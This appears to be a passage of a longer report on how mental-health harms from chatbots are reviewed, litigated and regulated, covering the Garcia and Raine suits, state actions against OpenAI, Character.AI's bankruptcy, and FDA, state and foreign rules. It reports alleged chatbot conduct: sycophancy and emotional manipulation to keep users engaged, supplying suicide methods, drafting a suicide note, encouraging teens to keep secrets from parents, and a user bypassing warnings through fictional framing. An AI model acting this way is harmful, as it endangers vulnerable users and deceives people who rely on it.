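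Requiring approval before sale gives reviewers the most power, and regulators already do this for many medical devices. It suits a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, because the maker can test that claim in a trial. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which people also use to write code and plan holidays. For general-purpose chatbots, audits with a guaranteed right to publish seem a more practical first step, since outsiders can already test the models but cannot see how real conversations go wrong.

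### Objections to outside review

Automated tests are cheap. Belli and colleagues estimate that VERA-MH costs about $220 to run on one company's model. Clinicians' time is much more expensive, and a small company could struggle to pay for an audit that OpenAI could easily afford. Regulators could scale the requirements to the number of users, although a small companion app can still be dangerous to the people who rely on it.

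Review can also delay improvements. If a new model handles suicidal users better than the old one, people are left with the worse version until the review is finished. A fast track for urgent safety fixes, with a fuller review after release, would reduce this problem.

Clinicians can set minimum standards even though they will not agree on every reply. A reviewer could block the release of a chatbot that gives suicide methods or fails to ask about obvious danger, and publish the disagreement when clinicians differ about tone. However, Bentley and colleagues' results show that even minimum standards are hard to set. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two extremes of the scale, because the answer to a single question could change the rating.

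The hardest problem is that products change after review. OpenAI replaced the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after seven weeks, so an eight-week study like the Therabot trial would have outlasted it. A company can also quickly change the system prompt, filters or memory while the model keeps its name. Companies could rerun automated tests after every such change and send clinicians the conversations where results had worsened. An auditor would need the record of changes to check that they had.

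## What courts have decided

In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that outside reviewers rarely see. Since October 2024, families and state governments in the United States have brought dozens of suits against chatbot companies. Judges have let some go forward, but by early December 2026 none of the main cases had produced a verdict on whether a company was responsible for a user's death.

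### What plaintiffs have to prove

The suits mostly apply old rules about dangerous products, careless conduct and false advertising to chatbots. The details vary by state, but the main claims work roughly as follows.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
| --- | --- |
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous, and this caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk that users would not expect and did not warn them adequately, and a warning would probably have prevented the harm |
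| Negligence | The company had a duty to take reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to do so |
| Wrongful death | The company's wrongful conduct, such as negligence or selling a defective product, caused a death, and the relatives suffered losses as a result |
| Deceptive trade practice | The company made claims that were likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them |

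Families have reason to claim defective design because, under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. But this rule applies only to products, so chatbot companies have argued that their software is a service, or that its output is speech.

Causation may be the hardest part for the families to prove. They must persuade a jury that the company's conduct probably contributed to a particular death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, which they often treat as an independent decision, although there are exceptions.

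### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI since April 2023, mostly to talk to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, according to Legal Newsline. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she alleged that he had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot called "Dany".

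Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied companion apps). She also sued Google for allegedly helping to develop the technology. Character.AI responded that it cares deeply about its users' safety.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Judge Anne Conway therefore did not find, in her order of 21 May 2025, that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

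*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, a 2025 article, lists Garcia's claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Judge Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim but let most of the others proceed, including those against Google.

*Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the passage in which Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about "ideas or expressions within the app". For example, a claim that the app let children sign up without checking their age would be about a defect, while a claim that a character had expressed a bleak view of life would be about an idea.

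Many complaints about chatbots fall between those examples. If a company trains a model on users' approval and the model then agrees with a suicidal user, the user's family could blame the training method, while the company could reply that the family is objecting to what the model said. Conway's distinction does not clearly settle such a case.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through the courts. Character.AI argued that the amendment protected its chatbot's output, and that a ruling against the company could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

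Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. Futurism reports that she thought the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she also found that users have a right to receive the chatbot's output, and that the company could rely on that right in its defence. This left the First Amendment question open, and the company could have raised it again with a fuller argument.

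FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was mistaken.

The comparison with other media is imperfect because a songwriter chooses the lyrics and every listener hears the same song, while a chatbot generates its reply for one user and nobody at the company chose the words or knew them in advance. But developers choose how to train and instruct a model, much as an editor shapes a magazine, and people use chatbots to get information and ideas. A court could also decide that the output is speech but still let a family sue over a missing age check or a failure to warn.

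### The Garcia settlement

The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and Conway dismissed the case the same day. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to the television station KEYT. The terms were not made public.

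The settlements spared the families a trial and removed the risk of a verdict against the companies. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed what Conway had written about products and speech. Her order doesn't bind other judges, though lawyers can cite it.

In the law blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the order to encourage more lawsuits but warned that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope. More suits followed, most of them against OpenAI.

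### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. According to their complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025 and later helped him draft a suicide note.

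The parents allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT human-like language and false empathy that encouraged attachment, told the model to assume that users meant well, and shortened safety testing to release GPT-4o early. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but the company did nothing. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their main product claim is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

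The parents also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide. It is debatable whether this made ChatGPT more dangerous, since clinicians generally advise staying in conversation with a suicidal person. The parents' case would be stronger if they could show that OpenAI did not adequately replace the safeguard.

OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. Besides pointing to his earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's many referrals to help, it says that he:

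- got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a fictional character
- found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform
- told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him
- broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm

Adam's use of other sources bears most directly on causation, because it suggests he might have found the same information without ChatGPT. The terms of use seem a weaker defence. Manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a suicidal teenager using a chatbot to discuss suicide is easy to foresee. The referrals could support either side, because they show that ChatGPT often directed Adam to sources of help, but also that it had repeatedly detected danger.

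OpenAI's August 2025 admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations could support the parents' case too. But it came four months after Adam died, so the parents would still need evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT.

A family that sues must hand over evidence. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of the people who attended. Their lawyer called the requests "despicable". The company may have been looking for witnesses to Adam's state of mind, but such requests could deter other grieving families from suing.

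### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge now handles the questions the cases share, but each plaintiff must still prove what happened to a particular person.

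The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of eight of these cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four include a claim of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as evidence or proof of carelessness, depending on the state.

The family of Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods. In messages cited in the case, Shamblin told ChatGPT on the morning he died that it was time to end his life, and it replied with an affectionate farewell.

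The number of cases has grown quickly. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

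One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without being asked and romanticised death. He also alleges that it complied when Mathias asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

The Habib case differs from Raine in two ways. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental illness. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that an earlier illness explains his death. His last conversations also took place after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the case may test whether a newer model was safe.

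Tech Justice Law filed two other suits at the same time for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Both are recovering. If either case goes to trial, the jury will have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the illness, a question researchers have not settled.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which if accepted would defeat the strict liability claims. In an earlier case over social media, a California court held that the platforms were not products under strict liability law. But it let a negligence claim go forward, finding that neither the First Amendment nor the federal law that protects online platforms barred it. If Ethan Schulman, the judge in the ChatGPT cases, took the same approach, the families could still sue for negligence but would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Whether ChatGPT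 is a product was still undecided at the start of December.

A suit against OpenAI over the Soelberg killing is in federal court, outside this proceeding, and the judge refused to pause it while the state cases continue. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk of violence towards others.

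### Lawsuits by states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states each sued in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers, and that their complaints share long passages.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They call its safety measures a façade. Their examples include the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, guardrails that are easy to get around, and an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

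The states allege that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent, and they cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

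These suits largely avoid the hardest question in the families' cases, because a state that sues over deceptive claims usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can compare what the company promised with what it knew, and internal test results would be important evidence. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that it released a sycophantic model in April 2025, which could help the states. But it withdrew the model within days, and releasing a flawed product is not in itself deceptive.

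*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its safeguards for teenagers, break reminders and work with outside experts. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. But a few teenagers could spend hours a day on it, and a teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it, as Adam Raine did.

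OpenAI also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The states may instead want a settlement like Meta's. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI could change ChatGPT much sooner than a trial would, but like the Garcia settlement, it would leave the legal questions unanswered.

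### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company has not said how much of these losses came from lawsuits, so its filing is weak evidence that litigation alone can bankrupt a chatbot company.

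The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the company behind the earlier $10 million bid, won the app, the brand, the AI models and users' accounts. It offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other benefits that brought the total to over $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The licence doesn't include the app or users' chats.

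The main objection to the sale had concerned children's conversations. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) now promises that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. This meets much of the objection, but it would probably not cover a child whom the company mistook for an adult. The company says that adults' chat histories will transfer so they can keep using the app. The attorneys general also want the buyer to remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments.

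The sale could also affect people who have unresolved claims against the company. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The new owner could then generally run the app without being liable for harm that occurred under the previous owner. Injured users and their families would have to seek compensation from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, equal to about five months of the company's recent losses.

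The bankruptcy court in Delaware is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves, the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

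## What laws and regulators require

Most lawsuits follow harm, whereas regulation can set rules in advance. Health regulators, however, usually look first at what a company says its product is for. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may have to prove that it is safe and effective. If the company sells the same software for stress relief or conversation, it usually doesn't have to, even if the users are just as depressed.

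### The line between medical device and wellness product

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intention largely by the company's claims, such as its advertising. An app is probably a device if its maker claims it reduces the symptoms of major depression, but probably not if the maker claims only that it helps users feel calmer in the evening. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* notes that general wellness products fall outside the FDA's device oversight. A middle group of low-risk products may count as devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for them, as its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) explains.

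The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from Congress's auditor. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review but doesn't guarantee approval. GAO also reports that experts worry wellness chatbots described as using therapeutic methods can mislead people into expecting care comparable to a professional's.

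These rules can put a company at a disadvantage if it makes a medical claim, because it then has to prove that claim. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was a major reason. Woebot's users could still take the same problems to ChatGPT, which makes no medical claim and needs no authorisation.

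### The FDA's advisory meeting

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to assess mental health devices that use generative AI. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, where most emotional conversations with chatbots take place.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused therapy. Members saw a likely benefit in earlier and wider access to treatment, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. They also discussed a one-tap button for reaching emergency help.

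The committee thought a waiting list might not be an ideal comparison in trials. The Therabot trial used one, and this is its main weakness. The committee also wanted companies to count missed warning signs and keep collecting data after release.

FDA staff then asked about progressively riskier changes to the imaginary product: selling it without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to several conditions. Committee members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and suggested that an autonomous version might have to perform as well as one with human involvement. When staff proposed a version for depressed children, the group fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt said, according to Law360.

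The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, asking how to assess risk, test products before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Patients, care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). A discussion paper imposes no duties, so a company that wants to sell an AI therapist still has no detailed standard to meet.

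### Duties on companion chatbots: California's SB 243

American states have moved faster, mostly by regulating how a chatbot behaves rather than what it claims to treat. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants.

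According to *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong's (2026) analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, the definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

An operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot, has these duties:

- It must state that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
- It must have, and publish details of, a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
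- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.
- From 1 July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued and what protocols it uses.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum helps people whose losses are hard to measure in dollars, but they still have to show that the violation injured them.

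The referral counts in the annual reports will be hard to interpret. Suppose one company reports 10,000 referrals and a rival of the same size reports 50,000. The rival may detect more people in danger, show more banners to people who are fine, or have more distressed users. The statute doesn't require companies to report missed cases, false alarms or the number of people who contacted a helpline, figures that would help to separate these explanations.

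### Limits on AI therapy: Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act came into force in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy performed by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. If a therapist records a session for AI to process, the client must consent in writing. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

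The Act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so coverage again depends partly on a product's intended use. A company that calls its product a therapist risks a fine, but a general-purpose chatbot may have much the same conversation with the same user. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app sold for AI therapy, had stopped serving people in Illinois, while ChatGPT remained available to them.

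Since July 2026, a narrower rule in Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The rule targets a clear deception without restricting supportive conversation.

### New York and the state laws of 2026

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. These reminders are for adults as well as children, unlike those in SB 243.

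Other states followed quickly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as a new generation that also covers design and how companies keep users engaged. Both laws include protections for minors, which MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes. Many of the new laws are not yet in force, and WashU Law lists when several of them take effect.

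| Law | Main requirements | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, therapy law | No therapy by AI | Since August 2025 |
| New York, first companion law | Suicide protocol and regular reminders for all users | Since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide protocol, protections for known minors | Since January 2026 |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | AI may not pose as a licensed professional | Since July 2026 |
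| Oregon, SB 1546 | Crisis referrals; no simulated romance with minors; private suits | From January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Hourly reminders for minors; protocols that cover eating disorders | From January 2027 |
| New York, second companion law | No "unsafe" features for minors | From January 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | Age checks, design limits and audits | From January 2027, but mostly from July |
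| Idaho and Nebraska | Safety rules for conversational AI | From July 2027 |

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen kinds of feature with users under 18. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can seek damages, the closure of a chatbot or the destruction of data.

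California named its newest law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot may not, by default, carry memories from one conversation to the next or send a child push notifications, and a child may use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to feel emotion, praising the child excessively or discouraging breaks.

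The text gives operators two options when a threat of self-harm is imminent, although Lecher writes that they will have to alert parents to such threats. They can notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. They must tell a parent, where practicable, if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

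The law also bars chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the product is an FDA-regulated medical device. The FDA has authorised no such chatbot, so for now the law effectively bans AI therapy for children in California.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier version that required annual audits, gave qualified researchers a way to obtain audit data and expressly allowed punitive damages. The final law requires an audit by 2029 and then normally every two years, and has no provision for researchers or punitive damages. It also exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most companion apps.

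Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific protections for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't take effect until 1 July. Unless lawmakers correct this, California's three-hour reminders for children will lapse for six months. The duty to have a suicide protocol will stay in force during that time.

### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion products make money, how they test for harm to children and how they enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, and they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

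By October 2026 the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation appears to cover more than mental health, and a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. But the FTC could obtain internal records that outside researchers lack.

Congress has debated several chatbot safety bills but enacted none. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Other proposals are less strict. The SAFE KIDS Act focuses on safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI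 chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House passed a package of child safety bills by a large majority in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the Senate had different versions of some of the bills. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, including some on chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

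In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a legislative proposal that would override many of those laws but exempt those on child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California and New York have both passed new ones since. If Congress adopted the proposal, protections for adults, such as New York's reminders, would be at greater risk than those for children.

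### Other countries

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to be designed to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

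The requirement of significant harm makes the manipulation ban hard to apply to companion chatbots. In De Freitas's experiment, a hint that there was one more thing to say kept people in the chat for about a minute and a half. A regulator would need evidence that many such delays add up to significant harm.

Italy used existing data protection law to act against Replika. After its 2023 order, the Italian data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages effectively. Because the case concerned data protection, the authority did not have to prove that the companion had harmed anyone's mental health, and the fine left open whether the product was safe for adults.

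China has regulated emotional dependence more directly. It published draft rules on human-like interactive services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft barred companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives and required them to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide, which would need an enormous staff on a service the size of ChatGPT.

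Since March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required companion chatbot companies to keep children from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that break the codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million. The online safety regulator had already ordered four companion chatbot companies, including the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.

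Britain has no general AI statute. Its Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and for services where users share content with one another, so a companion chatbot that talks privately to one person can fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Whether British medical device law applies to a product depends on its intended purpose, as in America.

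### How well the rules match the failures

Outside testers can check some of these rules by talking to a chatbot, but others require access to a company's records.

| Failure | Rule aimed at it | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No referral after a clear statement of suicidal intent | SB 243's protocol | Whether a test user gets a referral |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | No specific duty in SB 243 | The reply, but not how often real users are missed |
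| Guilt or flattery to keep a child talking | Adam's Law and New York's second law | Replies to accounts registered to children |
| Endorsing an adult's delusion | No specific duty in either California law | The reply, but not its effect on users |
| A parental alert that never arrives | Adam's Law, if the company chooses alerts | Test accounts only; real cases need company records |
| Withdrawing a companion without warning | No duty in either California law | Whether the company gave notice |

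The rules best address obvious failures, which the best current models already tend to avoid. SB 243 requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, so it may not apply when a user only hints at them. It does not require the chatbot to ask whether the user is safe, the step that chatbots most often omitted in Bentley and colleagues' test. A chatbot could comply even if it gave a hotline number and then stopped inviting the person to talk, as OLMo tended to do.

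Adults get much less protection than children. Neither California law limits flattery or pleas to stay in the conversation when the user is an adult, although many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern adults.

Adam's Law addresses the weakening of safeguards in long conversations by limiting how long a session lasts and what the chatbot remembers. But it makes no explicit exception to the one-hour limit for a child in crisis, so a company could follow the rule and cut off a teenager who had just disclosed a suicide plan, unless its crisis protocol prevented this.

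### Objections

Rules on what a chatbot may tell a user are open to challenge under the First Amendment. Courts usually apply a demanding test to laws that single out speech for its content, and Judge Conway's order in the Garcia case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. A required referral or a default time limit seems easier to defend than a ban on flattery. Gluck told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold towards every teenager.

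Restrictions can also take support away from people who have little else. In Illinois, someone who can't afford a therapist has lost access to some products designed for therapy but not to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that those products are more dangerous than the general-purpose chatbots that remain, and the state's case for its ban is weaker without that evidence. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that differing rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well.

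Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children. Under Adam's Law, an operator must determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so adults may have to prove their age to talk for more than two hours a day. Eichen and Leong expect acceptable methods to include facial analysis and government identification, but a user's own statement of age will not be enough. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

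Enforcement may be the weakest part of Adam's Law. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so the maximum for 10,000 children would be $50 million or $150 million. But a prosecutor first has to discover the violation, and the full audit reports are confidential. The public will see only a high-level summary that the company posts.

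McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products. If lawmakers exempt general-purpose chatbots, the rules won't cover the products that people in distress use most.
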